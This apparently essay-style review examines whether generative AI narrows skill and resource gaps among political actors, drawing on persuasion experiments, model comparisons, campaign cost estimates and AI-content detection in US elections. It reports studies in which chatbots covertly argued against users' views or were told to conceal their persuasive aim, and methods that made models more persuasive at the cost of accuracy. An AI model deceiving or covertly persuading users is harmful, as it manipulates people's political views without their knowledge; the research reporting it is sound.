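So far, novices and experts seem to use AI tools differently. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), researchers observed 8 experts and 12 novices working with AI. Experts tended to explore the data first, divide the problem and steer the AI, while novices tended to paste in the task and approve the AI's output. Seven novices overstated how much of the work they would do themselves, and none understated it. A first-time candidate could similarly approve an AI's strategy while believing it was largely their own.

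It is also unclear how far delegation will spread. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) compared published instructions for AI agents with descriptions of occupational tasks, and found that delegation lagged in the top occupations. The researchers suggest that this work relies on unwritten expertise, judgment and personal contact, which are hard to specify in advance. But people in those jobs may also prefer not to delegate, and only data from later years, with better agents, could distinguish between the two explanations.

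Over time, the habit of approving AI output could widen the gap. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which sufficiently good AI can split a population into skilled people who check its output and improve, and weaker ones who over-rely on it and lose skill. The Argentine experiment found little sign of such a loss, but its follow-up test came only minutes after people stopped using AI.

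### Where weak users could get judgment

Some political judgment may be skill with AI, which newcomers could learn faster than judgment that takes years of experience. For *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan had 179 students spend three days teaching themselves how language models work, some using only ChatGPT and others using only conventional resources. Skill at prompting ChatGPT and checking its answers predicted who gained most from it, while grades and prior knowledge did not reliably do so. In the IG experiment, however, Candelon and Bojinov describe the technologists as highly capable with AI but still unable to write a good marketing article. Perhaps skill with AI is enough for learning a textbook subject, where answers are easy to check, but not for work that depends on the taste of a particular audience.

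Simple guidance may also help. When Anand and Idan gave novices a list of the main topics and an order to study them in, average exam scores rose from 38% to 45%, and the spread of scores shrank by about a third. The evidence for the rise is weak, but the novices with the least AI skill seemed to benefit most. An extra hour of study a day made no difference. David Holtz, who worked on the Kenyan trial, told Columbia Business School that some evidence shows human coaches can help people use AI advice well. A party could give its new candidates a checklist and a coach at little cost, while an independent would have to find or pay for them.

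## Whether AI makes human persuasive skill matter less

AI can conduct an entire text conversation with a voter, whereas a candidate who prepares for a debate with AI still has to deliver the arguments, and an organizer who plans a campaign with it still has to pick a plan. If AI is also more persuasive than any person in these conversations, an actor with gifted advocates loses an advantage over an actor without them. People who expect AI to help the least skilled think anyone will be able to obtain persuasive power. People who hold the other two positions expect the advantage to move to whoever chooses and directs the models best, or whoever can reach the most voters with them.

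### AI against expert persuaders

The best evidence comes from four experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues ran between October 2025 and May 2026, covering 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants discussed one of ten British policy proposals with a person or an AI, and nobody told them which. The table shows how much each group of persuaders changed participants' views.

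| Persuaders | Background and preparation | Persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | Online survey workers with no preparation | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | About 10,000 career conversations each; a week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| 87 tournament winners | The best of 1,154 laypeople in a four-round contest | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | Semifinalists or better at major international competitions; 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
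| 43 of these debaters, after coaching | Another 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
| AI | An instruction to persuade with facts and evidence | 13.9 |

The figure for AI is an average over the first two experiments. Pooling all three lowers it by about a point, but AI still leads the uncoached debaters by 4.6 points. The human persuaders had good reasons to try hard, because the best one in each group except the random laypeople won £1,000, and the debaters voted on which proposals everyone would argue about.

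None of the 275 people individually had an estimated effect as high as AI's. The highest was 9.9 points, for a coached debater. Because nobody had enough conversations for a precise individual score, these estimates are adjusted toward each person's group average, which would understate the effect of an exceptionally persuasive person. Without that adjustment, 3 of 318 scores were significantly above AI's, fewer than the roughly 16 expected by chance alone.

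AI also won over more of the participants who initially opposed the proposal it argued for. After talking to AI, 48% of them supported the proposal, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups.

### Speed and volume

AI's lead seems to come mostly from how much it can write. The elite debaters averaged 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds to write each one, while AI averaged 294 words and replied in under a second. In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues made some of the AIs reply at about the debaters' length and speed. The measured difference in persuasiveness between these AIs and the coached debaters was zero, with a margin of error of less than two points either way.

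AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 at human speed. Across the human and AI conditions in the first two experiments, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Each extra claim might persuade people a little more, or a longer list might be more likely to include the argument a particular person cares about. People may also take a long list as a sign of a strong case. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

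The number of claims probably isn't the whole explanation, however. Judging by the reported increase after coaching, the coached debaters made fewer than five claims per conversation, yet they were as persuasive as the slowed AI, which made 12. They may well have been more persuasive per claim than the AI.

The coaching achieved little. Debaters could practice against the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their past conversations had moved the other person, and look up what AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made about 54% more claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only one point, which could be chance. People can't learn to type 294 words in a second, but they can copy a good habit, such as asking one more question, and the customer-support agents described earlier did pick up lasting habits from AI.

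This also limits how far the results apply outside text. On a doorstep or over the phone, AI can't talk much faster than a person without becoming hard to follow, so its lead might be much smaller. Even in text, the experiment may have slowed people down more than a campaign would. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human conversations, but a canvasser with a file of prepared answers could send a long one immediately.

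### Donations and fading effects

The fourth experiment tested whether AI could also persuade people to donate money. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. After a conversation about the charity, participants decided how much of a £1 bonus to donate. AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with a neutral chat, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

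AI's advantage was thus proportionally larger for donations than for opinions. But giving away part of a small bonus is easier than signing up for a monthly payment, and the canvassers had to work by text. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also found sizable effects on the signing of real petitions, so AI's influence on behavior extends beyond charity.

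Most of the change in opinion did not last, whether the persuader was human or AI. By the follow-up survey described earlier, AI's effect had fallen to 1.9 points and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. AI's lead therefore shrank from 5.6 points to 1.5. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the conversation. A skilled persuader, human or AI, is much more useful in the last week before a vote than in the previous spring, unless repeated conversations add up, which these experiments did not test.

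### What happens to the gap between persuaders

The difference between a random layperson and an elite debater was 3.6 points. If both hand their conversations to the same AI model with the same instructions, that difference disappears, because the AI does the persuading for both. Under the ratio rule in the small model earlier, the debater's share of the influence would fall from 64% to 50%. If only the layperson used AI, the layperson's share would be 63%. These shares are illustrative, since the two never argued over the same voter.

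The leveling follows from arithmetic and did not need an experiment to show it. Hackenburg and colleagues showed that an actor loses no persuasive effect by handing a text conversation to AI, even if its own advocates are world champions. They tested AI in place of people and did not compare a debater with a layperson when both had AI, so their experiments leave open whether a skilled person working with AI would outperform a novice working with AI, or AI on its own.

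A skilled person who edits AI's replies could make them more or less persuasive. In the Spanish debating competition, only the stronger students gained from ChatGPT, and a debater who gets more out of each claim might pick the best five of AI's 37 claims. But reading and editing every reply slows the conversation down, and most of AI's lead comes from speed. My guess is that, on balance, editing hurts in live text but helps in a speech or a letter, where nobody is waiting for a reply.

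The experiment on political opinions by Röttger and colleagues comes closest to testing AI assistance, and it suggests that the effect of AI on the importance of skill depends on how much the person contributes. When writers gave the AI only a number rating their agreement, its paragraph changed readers' impressions by an average of 10.5 points compared with the writer's own paragraph. When the AI rewrote a full paragraph by the writer, the change was 4.8 points. Rewriting presumably preserves more of the writer's own strengths and weaknesses. AI should therefore narrow skill gaps most among actors who leave nearly all the writing to it.

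Some human skill also went into the AI's performance. The researchers gave it the instruction that had worked best in earlier research, and the debaters had chosen the issues. A political actor has to make such choices itself.

The experiments also did not test persuaders whom people already know. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI's lead may not extend to messages between friends or from someone the recipient trusts. A tenant writing to a neighbor may still be more persuasive than any model, but a tenants' group can reach only a limited number of people this way.

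### Can a small actor get the same persuasive power?

If only rich actors could afford the most persuasive AI, a gap in resources would replace the gap in skill. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments on what makes a model persuasive, involving 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues.

Training a model with ten times as much computing power made it only about 1.6 points more persuasive. Among commercial models, computing power did not reliably predict persuasiveness, because their developers had trained them further in different ways. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o had an effect of 11.8 points, 3.5 points more than an earlier version. Grok-3 had an effect of 9.1 points, although it probably took more than ten times as much computing power to train as GPT-4o.

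The researchers then tried to make models more persuasive. Training them to imitate 9,000 successful conversations made no clear difference. It worked better to train a version of GPT-4o to predict how much a given reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the participant received the one with the highest prediction. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download and run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the earlier GPT-4o.

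Hackenburg and colleagues infer from the 2025 results that actors with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems. This is harder than it sounds because the program that chose the replies was also a large commercial model, which the researchers had trained on 56,283 conversations for which they knew how far each participant's opinion had moved. At £12 an hour, the rate for participants in the later experiments, that many nine-minute conversations would cost about £100,000 in pay alone. Such data is also hard to get for free. The team withheld most transcripts from its 2026 study, partly because people could use them to train persuasive models.

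A cheaper method is to let a model practice persuading another model. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) describes a still smaller Llama model that became better this way at persuading simulated listeners, rather than real people, but remained well behind the leading models.

Most small actors don't need to train a model because they can pay for a commercial one, and the 2025 results for commercial models favor them. Choosing among candidate replies made these models only about 0.6 points more persuasive, so a campaign that can afford its own training gains little over one that uses the same model without it. Giving the model personal information about the participant added 0.4 points, so a national party's voter data may help it decide whom to contact but does little to make the conversation more persuasive.

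Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence produced a persuasive effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for simply telling it to be persuasive. Anyone can copy an instruction like that from a published paper.

The drawback is lower accuracy. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of the methods they tested in 2025 would move people 15.9 points, with about 30% of its claims inaccurate. The errors themselves don't seem to persuade people, because telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. An honest actor therefore loses no persuasive power by refusing to lie, but it may have trouble catching the errors. Nobody can check 37 claims during a 14-minute conversation, and participants in the 2026 experiments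 were barely more likely to feel that their partner had made things up when more of the claims were false. A party can have staff check the most common claims in advance, while a tenants' group may not learn that a claim is false until an opponent points it out.

### Choosing a model

Some commercial models are more persuasive than others. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven of them on 19,145 participants. They measured the change in the percentage of people taking the model's side, a different scale from the persuasive effect used so far. On the minimum wage, the change was 16.7 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 14.5 for GPT-5, 13.6 for Gemini 3 and 10.7 for Grok 4, and the order was the same on immigration. Import AI (2026), a newsletter on AI research, likewise lists two Claude models as the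 strongest persuaders in the study with the elite debaters.

Claude's effect was thus about 1.6 times Grok's on the minimum wage, while the elite debaters' effect was about 1.8 times the random laypeople's. The scales differ, so the comparison is rough, but an actor who picks the wrong model may lose nearly as much persuasive effect as one who relied on ordinary advocates did before. Picking the wrong model is much easier to correct, at least while suppliers will sell to anyone. Chen and colleagues also report only one conversation in which a model declined to take a side.

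In an earlier round on immigration, even the least persuasive AI moved 18.8% of people, compared with 13.5% for a 30-to-60-second video modeled on a campaign ad. A conversation takes much longer than a video, though, so the AI had more of each participant's attention.

The best instruction depended on the model. Telling Claude Sonnet 4.5 to rely on information raised its effect from 17.4 to 20.3 percentage points, but the same instruction cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 to 11.0. These estimates are imprecise, but GPT-4.1 had shown a similar drop in the earlier and larger round. A volunteer who applied the 2025 paper's advice to GPT-5 could have cut the model's effect almost in half, while one who just asked GPT-5 to be persuasive would have done as well as someone using Claude with its best instruction. Since new models appear every few months, actors that can afford to keep testing have an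 advantage, though a novice may sometimes find the best instruction by chance.

An actor that can't or won't use a commercial supplier can reasonably fall back on a model that anyone can download. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) compared Claude Sonnet 5 with one such model, the Chinese DeepSeek V3.2, in single conversations about a universal basic income (regular government payments to everyone). DeepSeek's effect was about two-thirds of Claude's, and some of the difference could be chance. That is still a disadvantage, but a smaller one than the laypeople had against the debaters.

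### Getting people into the conversation

Almost everyone in these experiments was paid to talk about politics. Velez and colleagues mainly wanted to find out what happens when people instead use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built one comparable to ChatGPT and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, the chatbot began to argue against some participants' views on basic income whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. Other participants used an unmodified version for the full eight weeks, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

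Eight weeks of covert argument would have moved a ballot vote on the proposal by an estimated 1 percentage point, and the single open conversation would have moved it by an estimated 21. On the researchers' five-point attitude scale, the shifts were 0.05 and 0.49, or about 1 and 12 points on a scale of 0 to 100. The open conversation was therefore about as effective as the AI in the experiments with debaters.

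The covert arguments failed partly because most people rarely or never saw them. Basic income came up in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of participants never encountered it, even though the researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics to create more openings. The arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words compared with 212 in the open conversation. Even among people who received them, the effect was only about a fifth as large as that of the open conversation.

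Forgetting may explain some of this difference. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while a covert argument could be weeks old by the final survey. When they looked only at people with an opening in the last 24 hours, the estimated effect on those who received the argument rose to about two-fifths of the open conversation's. But they had not planned this analysis, and people who happened to discuss the economy that day may differ from the rest.

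Participants with the covert chatbot also rated it as more biased and were less willing to keep using it or recommend it to a friend. This is mainly a problem for model suppliers, because few other political actors control a chatbot that people use every day. A tenants' group would have to persuade openly, which works far better, but only if voters agree to talk, and voters seldom start such conversations themselves. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic, Claude's developer, in which elections and voting made up about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, a few weeks before the midterms.

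A campaign could instead use its chatbot to canvass voters. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested how disclosure changes people's reactions to such a chatbot. It was presented to 1,500 British adults as campaign outreach, on issues where earlier AI persuasion had worked well. The chatbot moved people by 12.6 points with no label and 13.1 points with a prominent label identifying it as AI. The effect fell to 6.3 points when participants also read its instructions, which included an order to conceal its persuasive aim.

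That is close to the 6.9 points that professional canvassers achieved, so full disclosure might remove most of AI's advantage over people. But the canvassers' partners had not read any instructions, and they might also have resisted if they had. The participants who read the chatbot's instructions also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and favored stronger penalties against it. A political actor that depends on its reputation may decide the extra points are not worth the harm to it.

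AI's usefulness also depends on what an actor wants to change. In American trials described in PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*, a six-minute conversation moved support for presidential candidates by nearly 4 points out of 100, much less than the typical effect on policy opinions. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* found that conversations could make people less sure of their views, but found no sign that they could make people more sure. AI may therefore be more useful to a group attacking a ballot proposal than to a candidate trying to rally supporters.

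Actors who can't get people to talk with their AI can still send them AI-written messages. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a 200-word message had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation with the same model, but the people who read it had agreed to take part. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will still see relatively little political news however much AI produces, and that AI will mostly reinforce existing patterns of exposure. If the tenants used the same model as the landlords, their conversations would be as persuasive, but they would still reach fewer people.

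## The case that money, reach and organization outlast early gains

Political scientists have argued since the 1990s about whether a cheap new technology can make up for a lack of money and reach. Supporters of the equalization thesis expected the internet to help small parties, which could build a website cheaply and speak to voters without going through newspapers or television. Supporters of the normalization thesis expected large parties to dominate online as they did elsewhere, because they could pay for better websites and already had the public's attention. The third position applies the normalization thesis to AI. A tenants' group might do unusually well with AI for a year or two, until the landlords' association adopts the same tools and backs them with its money and mailing lists.

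### Websites and social media

Campaign websites mostly fit the normalization thesis. Gibson and McAllister's *Normalising or Equalising Party Competition?* draws on surveys of candidates in four Australian elections. In 2001, 26% of Green candidates had a personal campaign website, compared with 41% of Labor candidates and 56% of candidates from the conservative Liberal–National coalition. By 2010 the figures were 31%, 69% and 83%. Green candidates rated the internet as more important than their rivals did, but a personal website needed its own domain name and, increasingly, professional design. Green candidates kept up on free social media, and in 2010 they were about as likely as major-party candidates to use Twitter.

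Labor candidates with a personal website received about 2.4 percentage points more of the vote than those without one, after accounting for incumbency, party workers and traditional campaigning. Green candidates had no detectable gain from websites, but a one-standard-deviation increase in their social media use was associated with 0.4 points more of the vote. The Labor result is significant only at the 10% level, and a good website may simply be a sign of a well-run campaign. Gibson and McAllister still judged the overall trend to be toward normalization.

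The pattern was similar in Europe. *The normalization of online campaigning in the web.2.0 era* (Koc-Michalska, Lilleker and colleagues, 2016) examines which features parties offered online before the 2009 and 2014 European elections in France, Germany, Poland and Britain. Parties with seats in their national parliaments generally had the most elaborate sites, and the smallest parties had the least elaborate. In Britain, some small parties were ahead of the large ones in 2009 but had lost that lead by 2014.

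Small parties did seem to get more out of interactive features. Estimates by Koc-Michalska and colleagues imply that offering two more of the 18 interactive features was associated with about 25% more votes for a party with 5% support nationally, and 7% more for a party with 30%. If each party would otherwise have matched its national result, those differences equal 1.2 percentage points for the small party and 2.2 for the large one, so here too, whether the gap narrowed depends on the measure. The researchers also could not account for the parties' offline activity.

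The most favorable evidence for equalization comes from Switzerland, where citizens regularly vote on national policy proposals. *Level Playing Field or Politics as Usual?* (Fischer and Gilardi, 2023) compared the camp supporting the government's position with the challengers in all 91 national votes from 2010 to 2020. It used a test that earlier researchers had proposed, which requires only that the gap between large and small actors be smaller online than in older media. Facebook met this requirement because the two camps' shares of posts were closer on average than their shares of newspaper advertisements, particularly from 2014 onward.

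The government camp still posted more in 58 of the 91 votes. Individual challengers posted 32% more than individual organizations on the government's side, and their posts drew 35% more likes, comments and shares. But an average campaign had 46 organizations posting for the government's position and 27 against it.

The comparison also favors Facebook somewhat. A quarter-page advertisement in the tabloid Blick costs 11,300 Swiss francs, while a Facebook post is free and takes only someone's time. Paid Facebook advertising would have been a closer match, but Swiss political actors disclose it only voluntarily, so Fischer and Gilardi left it out. They also did not test whether more balanced campaigning changed the outcome of any vote.

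### Gibson's cycle

Rachel Gibson, who worked on the Australian study, later proposed that such conflicting results come from different stages of a cycle. *The coming of age for paid digital campaigning* (Vanden Eynde, Put and Maddens, 2022) describes this cycle largely in terms of cost. Challengers try a new tool first because it is cheap and they have little to lose. As campaigns learn to use it well, they need specialists, so the cost rises and the advantage passes to actors who can pay. The cycle restarts when another cheap tool arrives. On this account, websites helped outsiders in the 1990s but then became expensive, and social media later followed the same pattern.

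Vanden Eynde and colleagues tested part of this with the spending records of 1,798 candidates in Belgium's 2019 federal election. Challengers were more likely than incumbents to pay for digital campaigning, and they spent a larger share of their budgets on it. But a larger share can still be less money, because Belgian law limited lower-ranked candidates to €5,000, while some at the top of their lists could spend more than €50,000. For example, a challenger who put 40% of €5,000 into digital campaigning would spend €2,000, while an incumbent who put in 10% of €50,000 would spend €5,000.

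Events have not always followed the cycle's order. Gainous, Segal and Wagner's *Is the equalization/normalization lens dead?* (2018) found that in American congressional races, social media brought more electoral benefit to candidates who spent more on their campaigns in 2012, but to those who spent less by 2016. The cycle predicts the opposite for a maturing tool, and the Swiss Facebook campaigns also compared better with newspapers in the later years. Some newer feature could have restarted the cycle, but almost any result would fit if researchers can decide afterwards which stage a tool was in. I think the cycle describes websites well and social media less well.

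### The same cycle with AI

Actors A and B from the earlier example can illustrate the cycle too. A again has skill 8 and B has skill 4, but A now reaches three times as many people as B, and AI can raise anyone's output to 14. Each actor's influence is output times reach, and the ratio rule determines each actor's share of the total.

| Stage | A's output × reach | B's output × reach | A's share |
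|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses AI | 8 × 3 = 24 | 4 × 1 = 4 | 86% |
| Only B uses AI | 8 × 3 = 24 | 14 × 1 = 14 | 63% |
| Both use AI | 14 × 3 = 42 | 14 × 1 = 14 | 75% |
| A doubles its reach | 14 × 6 = 84 | 14 × 1 = 14 | 86% |
| A triples its original reach | 14 × 9 = 126 | 14 × 1 = 14 | 90% |

When both use AI, the gap in what they produce closes completely, but A keeps most of its advantage. Its share of the influence is now 25 points above an even split, down from 36. B has 25% of the influence, up from 14%, so adopting AI too does not restore A's original share. To regain it, A would have to use its savings on writers to buy more reach, and it's unclear whether a real campaign would save enough.

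Under the difference rule, A gains even without extending its reach. With the same value of k as before, its share rises from 97% to 99% when both use AI, because the absolute gap grows from 20 to 28. Better writing is then more useful to an actor that can send it to more people.

Data from Germany's 2025 federal election provide a partial test of this argument. Kruschinski and Votta (2026), in *Party Equalization or Normalization Through Visual Generative AI*, examined 68,994 Facebook and Instagram posts from 37 parties. Posts with AI-generated images or video drew about 34% more engagement than other posts, and the increase was about the same for major and minor parties. If every party's engagement rose by the same percentage, each party's share would stay the same. Minor parties used AI in a larger proportion of their posts, but major parties posted so much more that they published 764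 AI posts to the minor parties' 181.

This is weaker evidence for normalization than it looks. The estimate for minor parties is imprecise, so their increase could have been considerably larger or smaller than the major parties'. The AI posts may also have done well because of their subjects or tone, which Kruschinski and Votta did not account for.

### What money still buys

Most obviously, money buys an audience. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated that persuading one voter would cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with traditional campaigning, including the cost of getting people's attention. At those prices, a challenger with $10,000 could persuade about 135 to 208 people by chatbot, while an opponent with $100,000 could persuade 1,000 without AI.

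The chatbots in that study were only about as persuasive as campaign advertisements. Newer models have done better, which should lower the cost per persuaded voter, but for both sides. Chen and colleagues also concluded that campaigns could expand traditional methods much more easily than chatbot conversations. The difficulty of expanding may matter less for small actors, since a council candidate might need only a few hundred conversations, while a presidential campaign would need millions.

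Voter data helps a campaign choose whom to contact, even though it does little to make AI conversations more persuasive. Suppose one in five of the people a campaign contacts is both eligible to vote and open to persuasion. If better data raises that to two in five, the campaign reaches twice as many persuadable voters with the same number of contacts.

Large actors can also find out which messages work. Suppose a campaign wants to know which of two AI-written leaflets moves opinion further. The usual formula for the number of readers it needs per leaflet is

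n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

σ is the standard deviation of people's ratings, and δ is the difference the campaign hopes to detect. The other numbers are set to give the campaign an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level. If σ is 25 points and δ is 2 points, the campaign needs about 2,450 readers for each leaflet. A tenants' group that can find only 250 readers for each will reliably detect only differences of about 6 points or more. Asking readers for their opinions beforehand would reduce the number of readers everyone needs, but the larger campaign could still detect smaller differences and test more leaflets.

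AI makes this advantage more useful because it can produce fifty leaflets as easily as two. The landlords can choose one from the test results, but the tenants, without testing, must rely on their own judgment, and weaker users did badly at this in the Kenyan trial.

Specialist staff and lawyers are harder to replace. Kruschinski and Votta suggest that richer parties may keep an advantage by paying for training, better tools and legal review. If a landlord threatens to sue over an AI-written leaflet, a tenants' group without a lawyer may withdraw it even if its claims are true. Established organizations tend to have slow, centralized procedures and more reputation to lose, but this probably delays their use of AI more than it prevents it.

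Some of the money goes into tools for only one side. Schneier on Security's *AI and the Future of American Politics* describes companies that use AI to draft fundraising emails, collect data on potential donors and compile dossiers on opposing candidates. Higher Ground Labs, a progressive venture fund with a significant focus on AI, reported $50 million in investments since 2017. Startup Caucus, a Republican-aligned counterpart, had announced a single investment of $50,000 since 2022. Not all of the $50 million went into AI. Both funds are aligned with established parties, and an independent candidate may have neither network to draw on.

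### The power of model suppliers

In the table, A and B use equally good AI, but model suppliers can change that. They set prices and decide which models to release and what those models will do for political customers.

Having more money mainly lets an actor hold more conversations. If two actors pay the same price per conversation, the richer one's conversations are no more persuasive. A supplier could create a difference in quality by keeping its best model for itself or for chosen customers. Hackenburg and colleagues predicted from their 2025 results that a model trained with 100 times the computing power of the largest ones they tested would be only about 3.2 points more persuasive. If A alone had such a model, its output in the table might rise from 14 to about 17, and its share from 75% to 78%. A would gain more by doubling its reach. However, an unreleased model could have a larger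 lead if its developer had also trained it better in other ways.

A supplier would have a larger effect if it refused to serve one side. Suppose it cuts off B, and B switches to a model that anyone can download. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, such a model was about two-thirds as persuasive as Claude, so B's output would drop from 14 to 9.3 and A's share would rise to 82%. If the supplier cut off A instead, A's share would fall to 67%. The supplier's choice of customer would move A's share by 15 points, more than the 11 points by which AI lowered it when both sides had access. Without a downloadable model, B's output would return to 4 while A's stayed at 14, and A's share would be 91%, higher than before either side had AI.

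A rule that applies to everyone can have unequal effects too. Kruschinski and Votta note that OpenAI's and Google's image tools have safeguards against realistic fakes of public figures, while Grok Imagine, built into the social network X, has fewer restrictions. A ban on such images does little harm to a party with its own photographers and plenty of genuine footage, and more to an outsider who relies on satire. Similarly, if a supplier stopped its models from arguing for positions it considered extreme, established parties would seldom notice. In experiments so far, though, commercial models have almost never declined to take a side.

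Suppliers could also become political actors themselves. They already have the reach that others must pay for, and a company that controls a model and a social network could use both to help a candidate it favors. But covert argument had only a small effect in the trial by Velez and colleagues, which suggests a limit to what a biased chatbot could do on its own. If a third of voters used such a chatbot and it shifted them by 1 percentage point, the overall result would move by about a third of a point, enough to decide only very close votes.

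### Could cheap AI stop the cycle?

The cycle depends on a tool becoming more expensive to use well, as happened when good websites and sophisticated social media campaigns came to require specialists. AI may be different because it can do some of the specialists' work itself. A volunteer can now ask a model to improve a leaflet or explain how to test it. If people need less expert help to use better models, the price of using AI well could keep falling even as campaigns become more sophisticated.

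Downloadable models strengthen this argument. Once a group has a copy, no supplier can raise its price or take it away, and the group can keep using it even if better models become expensive. A group would still need someone to set up the model and somewhere to run it, but it could share those costs with similar groups.

All of this makes output cheaper without giving B a larger audience. In the table, if both sides have equally good AI and A has three times the reach, B can't get beyond 25%, even if the AI is free. Free AI could make an audience more expensive, because more actors would compete for the same voters' attention. An outsider can sometimes reach more people when a popular account shares its material, but it can't count on that.

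The better reply is that the table may exaggerate the value of reach. A large campaign often contacts the same people repeatedly, and the tenth leaflet probably has less effect than the first. If influence grew only with the square root of reach, A would hold 63% of the influence once both used AI, not 75%. B might also reach everyone in a small enough contest. Volunteers can knock on every door in a council ward, and if A can do no more than that, equal output gives each side half the influence. The third position is therefore most convincing for national campaigns and least convincing for local ones.

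Early use of AI by outsiders will not show whether their gains last, because Gibson's cycle also predicts it. The evidence that matters would come once established actors had used AI as heavily as outsiders for several elections. If money and existing audiences then predicted results less well than they had before AI, and challengers were winning more votes, AI would have helped challengers in a way that websites apparently did not. Gibson and McAllister cite a study of British Columbia in which fringe parties did about as well after the internet arrived as before it.

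Researchers could get an earlier sign of whether AI is repeating the cycle by tracking how much a new group must spend to match the persuasive effect of the best-funded campaigns. If that cost keeps falling while those campaigns hire specialists and build their own tools, AI is departing from the cycle. The cycle is repeating if newcomers increasingly need the same specialists, or models that suppliers sell only to a few buyers.

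## What election campaigns show

The three positions disagree about whether outsiders or established politicians gain more from AI, and election campaigns are an obvious place to check. Researchers now know a fair amount about which American candidates publish AI-generated material and which advertisers pay to show it, but much less about whether it wins votes.

### Which candidates use AI

Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026), in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, listed 12,977 candidates who ran in American general elections between 2023 and 2025, for offices from mayor to US senator. They gathered text and images from the candidates' websites, X accounts and emails where they could find them. They ran the text through Pangram, a commercial AI detector, and used OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini to judge the images.

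The tools classified 7.6% of 29,996 text samples and 6.1% of 104,562 images as AI-generated. For text, the rate was 8.2% on X, 7.5% on websites and 3.7% in emails. AI content became significantly more common between 2024 and 2025 in races for state legislatures and the US House.

Gueorguieva and colleagues scored each candidate's campaign from 0 (no AI content) to 1 (only AI content). They then estimated how the score varied with each characteristic of a campaign, holding the others constant. This analysis covers the 6,285 candidates with complete data.

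| Comparison | Difference in AI score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbents vs. challengers | −20.0% | −24.6% to −15.4% |
| Candidates for open seats vs. challengers | −7.4% | −13.6% to −1.3% |
| US legislative candidates vs. state legislative candidates | +16.3% | +7.7% to +24.9% |
| Republicans vs. Democrats | +5.3% | +0.5% to +10.1% |
| 75th vs. 25th percentile of funding | +3.8% | +1.6% to +6.1% |

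Incumbency made the largest difference, which was large in relative terms but small in absolute terms. The estimates imply an average score of about 0.07 for challengers and 0.056 for incumbents, or about 70 and 56 pieces' worth of AI material per 1,000 comparable pieces of content.

More surprisingly, better-funded campaigns used AI only slightly more. A campaign at the 75th percentile of funding had $237,907, about twelve times the $19,581 of a campaign at the 25th, yet its AI score was only 3.8% higher. Lack of money evidently doesn't keep candidates from using AI. In Australia, by contrast, Green candidates had fallen far behind the major parties in their use of personal websites by 2010.

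The pattern of use seems to support the equalization thesis, but Gibson's cycle also predicts that outsiders will try a new tool first. The age of website text may explain part of the gap. An incumbent's website may still carry text from before ChatGPT existed, while a first-time challenger has to write everything from scratch. Candidates for open seats, who often need a new website too, scored 15.7% higher than incumbents. Comparing only posts on X, which campaigns write fresh each time, would help test this explanation.

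### What the detectors miss

The 6.1% figure for images is less reliable than it looks. Gueorguieva and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-mini on 340 images from an earlier study, which had labeled half of them AI-generated and half real. The model disagreed with 21.7% of the labels, more often by missing images labeled AI-generated than by flagging images labeled real. Images labeled real that it flagged as AI-generated made up 5.2% of the whole set, or about 10% of all images labeled real.

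If the model had wrongly flagged 10% of the real images that candidates posted, it would have flagged about 10% of their images even if no candidate had used AI. The reported share was only 6.1%, so false alarms must have been rarer on campaign images than in the test, perhaps because some of the test labels were wrong. It's hard to know how much rarer, so the true share of AI images could be well below 6.1%, or above it if the model missed many. The comparison between incumbents and challengers is more reliable, provided the detectors err about equally often for both.

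The study also leaves out video and anything a campaign does not publish. Consultants report using AI mostly for research and internal drafting, which no detector can pick up, so an incumbent's staff could use it heavily and still score close to zero.

Spending records show some of this hidden use. Gueorguieva and colleagues found 129 candidates in their data who had reported paying for AI tools, but their detectors found no AI content from about half of them. Most of the tools were for outreach or logistics, and only four candidates had paid for one that can generate images or graphics. Spending records also miss some use, because a candidate who uses a free chatbot has nothing to report.

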